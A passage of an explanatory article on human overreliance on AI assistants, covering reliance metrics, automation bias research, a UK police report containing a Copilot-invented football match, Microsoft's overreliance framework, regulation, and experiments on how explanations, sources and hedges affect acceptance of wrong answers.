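# Overreliance on AI assistants and interfaces that hide errors

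## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong or incomplete. Psychologists and engineers studied the same behaviour in cockpits and control rooms for decades before chatbots existed. It now concerns anyone who uses an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, because the text these products produce is equally fluent whether or not it is true.

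A British police report from October 2025 contains an example of overreliance. West Midlands Police wrote it for the local safety advisory group, which advises the city council on events such as football matches, about the risks of a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The police wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but no such match took place. An interviewee inside the force told the chief inspector of constabulary that the sentence came from a search with Microsoft Copilot (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). The chief constable, whose staff had not told him this, twice denied to MPs that AI was involved and then wrote to correct himself. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the MPs on the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force "failed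 to do even basic due diligence" on the information it received.

The invented match did not cause the ban on Maccabi's fans, because the advisory group had already recommended the ban on 16 October, eight days before it met to consider the report. But the group's chair meant to use the report to reconsider the ban, and the Home Affairs Committee also traced other doubtful claims, some of them in a police letter of 10 October, to an AI search. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police conduct, announced that it was investigating five people. One is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

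### Four outcomes

In the simplest case an output is either correct or incorrect, and the user either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is incorrect** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Underreliance means rejecting or redoing correct output. It wastes time and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, so a person who accepts or rejects everything does not achieve it. Microsoft's researchers define overreliance in nearly the same terms, as accepting incorrect or incomplete output.

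All of these words describe what people do rather than what they feel. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance from trust because someone can doubt an assistant and still use its answer when the deadline is in an hour. A survey about trust therefore cannot replace a measurement of reliance.

Researchers usually measure reliance with two rates. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, defines overreliance as the probability that a person agrees with the AI when it is incorrect, and underreliance as the probability that a person disagrees when it is correct. If an assistant makes ten mistakes and the user accepts eight of them, overreliance is 80%, no matter how many correct answers the assistant also gives.

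### Why an average conceals it

Many evaluations report only the share of tasks that people get right with the AI's help. That share can stay the same while overreliance grows.

In an invented example, an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 65 right. People working alone correctly answer 50 of those 65 questions and 13 of the 35 that the AI got wrong. A comparable group that sees the AI's answer beside each question correctly answers 56 of the 65 and 7 of the 35.

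| | AI is right (65 items) | AI is wrong (35 items) | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 50 (77%) | 13 (37%) | 63 |
| Aided people | 56 (86%) | 7 (20%) | 63 |

The AI made a large difference, but the last column shows none because the aided group gained six items where the AI was right and lost six where it was wrong. Without the AI, people would have correctly answered 13 of the items it got wrong, but when they could see its answer, they corrected only 7.

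The two middle columns give the measures that matter here. *Accuracy when the AI is right* is the share of those items on which the person's final answer is correct, and *accuracy when the AI is wrong* is the same share for the rest. Overall accuracy is their weighted average:

overall accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

where p is the share of items the AI gets right. Because p does so much of the work, the same behaviour can look good or bad. Keep the percentages in the table and let the AI be right on 80 items instead of 65. Aided people now score about 73 and unaided people about 69, and the product seems to help. Let it be right on only 50, and the scores are about 53 and 57. In every version the aided people correct one AI mistake in five.

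An average score can also be higher when people don't check the AI's answers. Someone who accepted all 100 answers unread would score 65, better than either group, but would catch none of the errors. This has made a good deal of research hard to interpret. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that when an AI outperforms people, a rise in joint accuracy may mean that users understood the AI better or that they deferred to it more.

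Agreement with wrong answers is an imperfect measure too. In the example, unaided people were wrong on 22 of the 35 items, and when the AI is wrong on a yes-or-no question, anyone else who is wrong gives the same answer. So many of the aided group's 28 agreements with a mistaken AI would have happened without it. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, then measure how often those who disagreed switch to it, which they call the switch fraction. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward the AI's suggestion. If a person guesses 100, the AI suggests 200 and the person settles on 150, the weight is one half.

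These measures suit experiments in which the AI gives one answer that is known to be right or wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, for example, 2,784 people looked at tables from corporate emissions reports and either accepted or flagged the values an AI had extracted. With a chat assistant, a user may keep one paragraph, rewrite the next and take only an idea from the third, so, as Liao argues, reliance is no longer a yes-or-no decision. What counts as good output can also be unclear. An applicant wants a persuasive cover letter, the employer wants a factual one, and rival applicants have an interest in fairness. Ibrahim and colleagues would instead judge the outcome by whether the user who relied on the model got what they needed.

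A more modest option for professional work is to count mistakes. The *error rate* is the share of an assistant's outputs that contain a mistake that matters. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the user notices and corrects before use. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing where the mistakes are, so it is easier in an experiment than in an office.

### Automation bias

Concern about overreliance predates AI assistants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that it may be impossible for a human operator to monitor an automated plant and step in when the controls fail. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators' skills also fade without practice. The plant's owners installed the automatic system because it does the job better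 than the operator, who cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously," because an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and make the readings look normal until the fault can no longer be controlled.

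The point about camouflage also applies to a lawyer reading a memo, perhaps with more force. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident prose as facts. Not all of the earlier discussion applies, though, because the lawyer is not watching a dial and can stop to spend an hour on a paragraph.

Psychologists later named the operator's problem automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It produces *commission errors*, in which a person follows wrong advice from the system, and *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a false citation in a legal brief can lead to a commission error, and a summary that leaves out an important exception can lead to an omission error.

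In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever an event occurred. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always correct.

The aided students did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average, against 83.68 for the unaided students, but they did much worse when the aid failed. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and the aided students missed 2.44 of these on average, while the unaided students missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. The aided students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one of them never did.

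The students followed the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They were undergraduates operating a joystick at the same time, so the rates should not be assumed to hold for doctors or accountants. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a warning that "AI can make mistakes" will be enough.

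### When people check

One explanation for why people follow an instruction that a gauge on the same screen contradicts is that they cannot help anchoring on the suggestion they see. Vasconcelos and colleagues defend a different explanation, a cost-benefit account in which people weigh, often without noticing, the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. On this account, people check when doing so takes little effort relative to the gain.

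A simple way to write this down is that a check is worth making when

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would find the mistake, L is the loss if the mistake goes through, and c is the verification cost, meaning the time, effort and knowledge the check demands. Suppose a memo has a 5% chance of a serious mistake, a check would find four such mistakes in five, and a missed one means ten hours of repair. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 hours, or 24 minutes. A ten-minute check pays and an hour's check does not.

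Suppose a better model makes mistakes a fifth as often. The same check is then worth only about five minutes of the user's time, so a ten-minute check is no longer worthwhile, even though each remaining mistake does as much damage as before. Better assistants can therefore lower the catch rate without anyone becoming careless. Users also have to estimate these quantities. Polished prose can lower their estimate of the chance of a mistake (q), and the loss from a mistake (L) often falls on somebody else.

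Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. When participants saw only the suggested exit, they overrelied more on medium mazes than on small ones, as expected if checking took more work. Highlighting the AI's path on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone. It made no clear difference in the small mazes or in the medium ones, where the team had predicted a reduction.

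Participants overrelied much less when they could easily check the explanation. When the AI's path appeared as a list of directions ("left, left, up"), which they had to trace step by step, they overrelied about as much as with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue at the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

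This is good evidence that overreliance depends on the effort of checking and on rewards. It is weaker evidence about real assistants, because the researchers gave every wrong explanation a visible error, a path that went through a wall. An assistant's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible error. Effort also may not fully explain the results of the NASA experiment, where checking took only a glance at a gauge. The joystick task may have made even a glance difficult, or the students may have fallen into a habit of obeying. Skitka's averages are consistent with both explanations.

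### How an error gets through

The cost-benefit account assumes that users can check the AI's output, but sometimes they cannot. An error can get past a user in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

If an assistant summarises a meeting and leaves out the one objection that mattered, a manager who was not there and has only the summary cannot detect the omission by reading more carefully, because the summary looks complete. The product has to show the manager something else, such as the transcript or a notice that the summary may be incomplete.

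*The screen allows a check, but checking takes a lot of effort.* In the maze experiment, the written directions included everything a participant needed, but using them meant tracing a long route word by word. A lawyer has much the same problem when a citation points to a 90-page judgment without giving a page number. The useful design change here is one that reduces the effort of checking, as the blue line did.

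*The user skips an easy check.* Football results are public, and looking up West Ham's fixtures for November 2023 takes a minute or two. The Straits Times, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), reported a starker case from Louisiana. After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's AI-written draft, the lawyer asked the chatbot to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. Showing more information on the screen would have helped little, because the lawyer was not reading it. A cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting an output, might help, as might harsher consequences for errors.

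The same error can fall under different headings depending on a person's expertise and where in the chain they encounter it. A specialist may immediately spot an error that would take a newcomer an afternoon to find. Whoever ran the Copilot search knew that the West Ham match had come from an AI tool and could have looked it up at once. The members of the advisory group saw it later, stated as fact in a police report, and had much less reason to check it.

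## Microsoft's framework for identifying overreliance risk

*Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) gives product teams a way to look for hidden errors in an AI assistant before customers run into them. It consists of a series of questions about the product's risks, followed by three goals for its design. The other authors are Ruth Kikin-Gil and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, and the version on Microsoft's website, *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, also credits Amy Heger and Kathleen Walker.

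The framework rests on two reviews of published research and on Microsoft's own studies of users. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) reviewed about 60 papers. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, March 2024) reviewed about 50 more, all on generative AI. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) derived the three design goals from barriers found in several studies.

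Vorvoreanu explained in a 2024 talk, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, that the group behind this work, which Vorvoreanu led, concentrated on generative AI and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers therefore know the products well, and they work for a company that wants people to keep using them. They list wrong decisions, threats to physical safety and "product abandonment" among the harms of overreliance.

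The framework covers assistants that write from a reliable data source, such as a specialist database or web search results. In this approach, which engineers call grounding, the product retrieves documents and a language model writes an answer from them. This restriction makes the problem easier because somebody can compare the answer with the documents, but it excludes brainstorming and much creative writing, where there may be nothing to compare. The framework also counts web search results as reliable, though they can be false. If an assistant repeats a false claim from a search result, checking the answer against that source won't reveal the error.

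### Three risk factors

A product team starts with three risk factors, answers the questions under each and writes down how high it thinks the risk is.

| Risk factor | Questions | How the team finds out |
|---|---|---|
| **AI mistakes** | What types of mistake can occur? How often? How easily can users detect them? | Systematic measurement, red teaming, user feedback |
| **Impact** | What happens when users accept a mistake? How does this differ by use and by stakes? | Impact assessment |
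| **User characteristics** | How do the risk and the impact differ between groups of users? | Existing research, surveys |

Microsoft gives three examples of mistakes: incorrect information, missing information, and a correct answer that does not address what the user wanted. The last two are easy to overlook because every sentence on the screen may be true. Rare mistakes may also be harder for users to detect than frequent ones, even though users run into them less often.

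To measure mistakes, a team can compare a sample of outputs with their sources, ask people to deliberately provoke failures (red teaming), or collect user feedback. Feedback is the weakest of these methods because users cannot report errors they never noticed, so a team that counts complaints will underestimate how common well-hidden errors are.

The impact of a mistake depends on what people do with the output. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that occasionally writes false summaries. The same error rate may be tolerable when someone summarises a film review for personal use and dangerous when the document is a legal contract. The IBM researchers also ask who will use the output and what it will become part of. The builder of a general-purpose assistant can only guess. Copilot's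 designers, for example, could not have known that a search result about a football match would end up in a police report.

Users are more likely to overrely on AI if they have low AI literacy, little knowledge of the subject, little experience of the task or high overall trust in AI. A team can use surveys to find out how many such users it has, but not how often they accept wrong answers.

Microsoft illustrates the result with an imaginary product X. It rates the product's risk as high because information missing from its documents could lead to costly business decisions, and higher still because the users are new to their jobs and know little about AI. Microsoft also suggests imagining the news headline that would follow, in this case "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data." The exercise is crude, but it makes a team specify who would be harmed and what they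 would lose.

### Three design goals

The second half of the framework concerns the interface, and each goal responds to a problem that Vorvoreanu's team found among users.

Most people, even advanced users, thought of generative AI as a kind of web search. Under the framework, products should therefore help users form *realistic mental models*, which means understanding what the assistant can do, what mistakes it makes and how often, and roughly how it works. A product can teach some of this on its opening screen, in tooltips or in the message shown while an answer loads. The product team then tests whether users understand, for instance, that the assistant generates text and doesn't only retrieve it.

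People were also reluctant to verify. Most products rely on what Vorvoreanu calls the "warning sticker strategy", a notice that AI-generated content might be incorrect. She thinks people have learned this, but the usual notice doesn't mention that an answer may be incomplete. A notice that appears under every answer also doesn't help people decide which answers to check. The second goal is therefore to *signal when to verify*. A product might highlight words to which the model assigned a low probability, hedge a doubtful claim or use a cognitive forcing function such as a confirmation step.

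People who wanted to check answers often found it difficult. Most products cite sources the way research papers do, and Vorvoreanu suspects that this format discourages checking because readers associate it with rigour. To *make verification easier*, a product could show more clearly how an answer relates to the source material and where the two differ.

The three goals fit the cost-benefit account of checking. A realistic mental model corrects the user's general estimate of the chance of a mistake, and a good signal raises that estimate for answers that are more likely to be wrong. Easier verification reduces the time and effort a check takes and may make the check more likely to succeed. None of the goals changes how large the loss is if the user misses a mistake, or who suffers it.

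Microsoft warns that many of these measures can backfire, because explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and so can the mere presence of sources. In the 2024 synthesis, Passi and colleagues also caution that cognitive forcing functions may cause underreliance, because they add mental work and lower users' opinion of the output. They advise against putting every recommended feature into one product, since the friction adds up.

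Under the framework, teams should therefore test each change with users. The suggested measures for verification aids are task accuracy, time on task and satisfaction, but these are not enough. Task accuracy is an average, so it can hide overreliance, and a user who missed an error may still be satisfied. Teams also need to report results separately for cases where the AI's output was wrong.

### Counting the errors that get through

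A rating of "high" is little help to a team choosing between two designs or deciding whether a new model is an improvement, because those decisions need a number. The answers to the framework's questions can supply most of the inputs for the calculation below, which is not itself part of the framework.

undetected errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and users catch 60 of the errors. The other 40 go unnoticed. A newer model makes only 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, but its users rarely see a mistake, so they check less and catch only 5. Now 45 errors go unnoticed.

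| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant (10% wrong, 60% caught) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Newer assistant (5% wrong, 10% caught) | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The more accurate assistant passes on more errors. These numbers are invented, and a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 10% is steep. If the catch rate for the newer assistant were 20%, both assistants would pass on the same number of errors, and above 20% the newer one would pass on fewer.

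The newer assistant makes only 50 errors in all, so it can lead to worse results only if users missed fewer than 50 of the older assistant's errors. If users had caught 30% of the older assistant's errors, they would have missed 70, and the newer one would be an improvement even if nobody checked its output. So the danger is greatest where people now check carefully, because their checking can decline the most.

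The count of undetected errors leaves out the users' time. People using the older assistant had to find and fix 60 errors, while people using the newer one fixed five. The time saved may outweigh the harm from five extra undetected errors if they are spelling mistakes, but the harm may be far greater if they are wrong drug doses.

An undetected error also doesn't prove that the user behaved foolishly. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from the researchers Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should accept the AI's answer. But if that answer turns out to be wrong, the decision still counts as overreliance under the usual definition. Fok and Weld would instead judge the person's strategy by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. That is a fairer way to judge a user, but the company still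 has to deal with the errors.

Because errors differ so much in what they cost, a team should do the calculation for each type of error and multiply by the harm:

total harm = the sum, over all types of error, of (undetected errors × harm per error)

A hypothetical assistant writes 1,000 meeting summaries, each with at most one mistake. It gets a figure wrong in 80 and leaves out a decision in 20. Readers usually notice the wrong figures but usually overlook the omitted decisions.

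| Type of error | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors that get through | Repair time per error | Total repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 80 | 75% | 20 | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Missing decision | 20 | 10% | 18 | 10 hours | 180 hours |

Missing decisions make up a fifth of the mistakes but cause about 95% of the harm. A feature that raised the rate at which readers catch missing decisions from 10% to 40% would save 60 hours, while one that helped them catch every wrong figure would save 10. A team that looked only at the error rate would probably build the less useful one.

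Experts can estimate the error rate by comparing a sample of outputs with the sources. To estimate the catch rate, the team can plant known errors in a test and count how many users correct. The test should include many errors, because a small number gives an imprecise estimate. If users catch 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the 40 undetected errors in the first example could be anywhere from 22 to 61. People probably also check more carefully when they know they are in a test than they do at work, which would make the estimate too high. The team should test experts and newcomers separately because they notice different things.

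### What the framework leaves out

The framework contains no thresholds or weights, so two teams could answer every question identically and still disagree about whether to release the product. Microsoft would probably reply that the right level depends on the product. In the 2024 synthesis, it tells teams to test "in context, for relevant tasks, with actual users", and on the website it concedes that overreliance "isn't a solved problem" and promises to update the framework. The differences between products are a good reason not to publish one threshold for every assistant. But a team could still write down, before testing, how many undetected errors of each type would delay the release, because without a threshold any result can look acceptable once the launch date is near.

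The framework's only note on agents is that the risk is higher when an AI can act without giving the user a chance to review the action. In the formula, the catch rate before the action is then zero. The other questions are written for cases where a person reads a response. A team assessing an agent that visits forty web pages and edits a dozen files would have to decide for itself what counts as an output, and whether an early mistake that spoils ten later steps is one error or eleven. The omission is defensible because the framework covers generated content drawn from reliable sources and doesn't claim to cover more, but it matters more as assistants turn into agents.

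Microsoft holds that people accept bad output "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors." That explains why a reader might not notice that a summary left out an objection. It explains less well why a Louisiana lawyer filed a corrected draft without reading it, or why people in the maze experiments accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was better. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

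Passi and colleagues observe that assistants produce long texts quickly, that checking them takes effort, and that some users lack the time or the wish to reflect. Vorvoreanu cites Eric Horvitz and Abigail Sellen's argument that generative AI requires of ordinary people the sort of vigilance once expected of airline pilots, and she concludes from it that much of the remedy is up to interface designers. The Microsoft researchers would presumably respond to criticism about workload by saying that it does harm by making checks take too much effort, which designers can reduce even though they cannot give a customer's staff more time.

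This is sound advice for designers. If a check takes two minutes instead of ten, someone with five minutes to spare can make it. But a faster check doesn't help an employee whose manager allows no time for checking, or one whose mistakes harm somebody else instead. The seller also has more influence over workload than the reply suggests, because promises of time saved affect how many people a customer thinks it needs. Vorvoreanu mentions marketing as a place to teach people about AI, but the framework includes no question about what the company's advertising leads buyers to expect.

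### Employers, researchers and lawmakers

The UK government has published advice for the employer's side of the problem. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) grew out of the introduction of Assist, a generative AI tool that the government's communicators use in more than 200 organisations. It sorts the risks of such an introduction into six categories:

- quality assurance
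- mismatch between task and tool
- perceptions, emotions and signalling
- workflow and organisational challenges
- ethics
- human connection and technological overreliance

Despite its name, the last category is mainly about replacing people with technology. The toolkit covers overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong output under quality assurance. There it includes questions that Microsoft's framework lacks, such as whether time pressure will prevent staff from checking, and whether managers will cut a team because they assume the tool can do the team's work.

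In one of the toolkit's fictional scenarios, an analyst named Nithya has to research an unfamiliar policy in a hurry. She quickly checks an assistant's answer for obvious errors and copies it into a briefing, and colleagues start citing it before anyone discovers that it is inaccurate. About four months after the toolkit came out, West Midlands Police put the invented West Ham match into its report.

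In another scenario, a manager named Sarah must review an AI tool's scores for job applicants. Each score comes with a plausible reason, and she assumes that her employer would not have provided an unreliable tool, so she changes nothing. The process nominally has a human in the loop, but Government Communications argues that such a person needs enough time, the relevant expertise and the authority to challenge the output. It compares disclaimers to "may contain nuts" labels, which people with allergies often miss. The scenarios are thought experiments, so they show how a failure could happen but not how often it does. Still, a builder working through Microsoft's questions might not think to ask whether a reviewer like Sarah is allowed to disagree with the tool.

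Ibrahim and colleagues want developers to measure overreliance itself, because features of a product or an office only indicate where it might occur. They propose that researchers record how much of an output people adopt, such as the number of words or suggestions, instead of only whether they accept it. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, as the previous section described, and collecting other evidence of how people use an answer, such as whether they click on the sources, what follow-up questions they ask and how confident they feel in the result.

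Clicks are the most practical of these, since a company can count them in a product already on sale. If nobody opens the sources, nobody is using them to check answers, but someone can also open a source without reading it. Outcomes matter most, but they can take a long time to appear because a user may believe a false answer for months.

The proposal comes from a position paper, so it offers research directions rather than a tested instrument. The paper addresses the objection that better models will eliminate the problem, arguing that a more capable system's errors are harder to detect because its output is more convincing. This is plausible, but only measurements can show whether, in a given product, the error rate falls faster than the share of errors users catch.

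The EU AI Act addresses overreliance through human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A tool like Sarah's would probably qualify, but an ordinary request to summarise a meeting normally would not. The European Commission's *Article 14* (2024) requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the article calls automation bias.

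Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, as the AI Act does, but the NASA experiment suggests that making people aware of automation bias does little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A regulator could inspect a warning or a training manual, but to find out whether reviewers catch errors, it would need the kind of measurement that Ibrahim and colleagues propose.

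The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 14 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

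The European Union also relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and employers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development. High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

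## Chat assistants: how explanations, sources and hedges change what people accept

When a chat assistant answers a single question, its designers can add an explanation, links to sources, a hedge such as "I'm not sure" or a permanent notice that the assistant can make mistakes. They can also show the reply to everyone or only to people who ask for it. Researchers test these choices by giving people a mixture of right and wrong replies and recording which ones they accept. Nearly all the participants so far have been members of the public or students.

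### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. One question concerned a Go board with one grain of rice on the first square and double the amount on each square after it. ChatGPT got the board's size wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, then opened the sources and found the mistake.

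Follow-up prompts helped much less than sources. In a second round, participants could ask ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step, state its confidence or try again. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 tasks. Over both rounds, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

The main experiment had 308 participants, all US adults recruited online. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each question correctly. Each question came with a reply from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation and half included three links, in every combination. Participants could open the links, but the researchers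 asked them not to search the web.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Theta is right** | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| **Theta is wrong** | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants. (Participants agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong.)

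Some wrong explanations contained a visible contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when the explanations were consistent. This evidence is weaker than the rest because only three explanations, for three particular questions, had such a contradiction.

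The choice between sources alone and sources with an explanation is another case where an average can mislead. Theta was right half the time, and participants did slightly better with sources alone. If the same percentages held for 1,000 answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would end up with about 742 correct answers with both features and 692 with sources alone. A team that looked at the average would therefore add the explanation, even though people would catch only 23 of the 100 wrong answers with it, compared with 32 without it. This calculation assumes that people would treat a better assistant as they treated Theta, which they probably wouldn't.

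### Why sources can help and still raise trust

Microsoft's framework includes a warning that the mere presence of sources can increase trust. Kim and colleagues found this effect too. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, participants who agreed or disagreed with it rated their confidence at 4.9 out of 7 if it had no sources and 5.4 if it did. Several wrote that links made an answer more credible, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

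Sources therefore have two effects. People who open them may find the mistake, while people who don't open them may feel reassured. Let k be the share of readers who open a source beside a wrong answer, r the fall in acceptance among them, and t the rise in acceptance among everybody else. Sources reduce overreliance when

k × r > (1 − k) × t

Sources may make readers who open them less likely to accept a wrong answer, but reassure readers who don't. If a quarter of readers open a source, acceptance of wrong answers falls overall only if the fall among them is more than three times the rise among the others. In the experiment, participants opened a source for about a quarter of the wrong answers that came with sources. They answered 37% of those questions correctly, compared with 24% when they left the sources closed and 20% when there were no sources. Reassurance therefore did no measurable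 harm here, though people who open links may also be more careful in other ways.

The quality of the sources probably explains the favourable result. They were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened a link beside a wrong answer had a good chance of finding the right fact. Kim and colleagues caution that broken links or poor sources would presumably not help and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Checking was also quick, because many answers were single facts, such as a population figure.

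Microsoft's warning and the experiment are therefore compatible. A product team that already counts clicks on sources can find out which applies to its assistant by taking a sample of wrong answers and checking whether reading their sources would reveal the errors.

### Hedges

A hedge suggests that readers should check an answer but, unlike a source, doesn't give them anything to check. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model's expressions of uncertainty change how people answer medical questions, in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Hedges reduced overreliance and increased accuracy, particularly when they were in the first person, like the one in the title. Participants rarely opened source links, so a hedge may lead people to doubt an answer without leading them to check it.

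The strength of a hedge depends on its exact words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a long list of opening phrases and recorded how often people relied on an answer that began with each one.

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
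| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 judgments per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, though the one between "not sure" and "certain" is too large for that. People also seem to treat "I would answer" as an endorsement, although it commits the assistant to very little.

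Because people respond so strongly to wording, a misplaced hedge does harm. For example, an assistant might give 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, to readers who accept 90% of plain answers and 40% of hedged ones.

| Where the hedges fall | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 18 | 72 |
| 20 hedges at random (4 on wrong answers, 16 on correct ones) | 16 | 64 |
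| 20 well-placed hedges (12 on wrong answers, 8 on correct ones) | 12 | 68 |

The random hedges keep readers from accepting two errors but lead them to reject eight correct answers. The well-placed hedges prevent six errors from being accepted, and readers reject only four correct answers. If the assistant hedged everything, readers would avoid all ten errors but reject 40 more correct answers, and in time they would probably learn to ignore the hedges. Numeric confidence scores for physicians and highlights on doubtful code also have to distinguish likely errors from correct answers.

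To hedge well, a model must estimate how likely it is to be wrong and choose words that readers will take at the intended strength. Researchers have started to measure how readers interpret such wording. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), they gave a model a question with a known answer and had it write 50 sentences giving that answer at five levels of confidence, the lowest of which was a refusal to reply. People then annotated the sentences. Because the answer stays the same, any difference in the annotations has to come from the wording. The researchers also benchmarked how several models express confidence.

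The leading developers ask their models to hedge this way. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Both policies discourage blanket hedging as well as bluffing. A customer can test whether a product follows them by comparing the error rates of its hedged and unhedged answers. If the rates are about the same, the hedges don't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

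### Answers that appear unasked

Most measures in this field leave out a third response, saying "I don't know." Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this response in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

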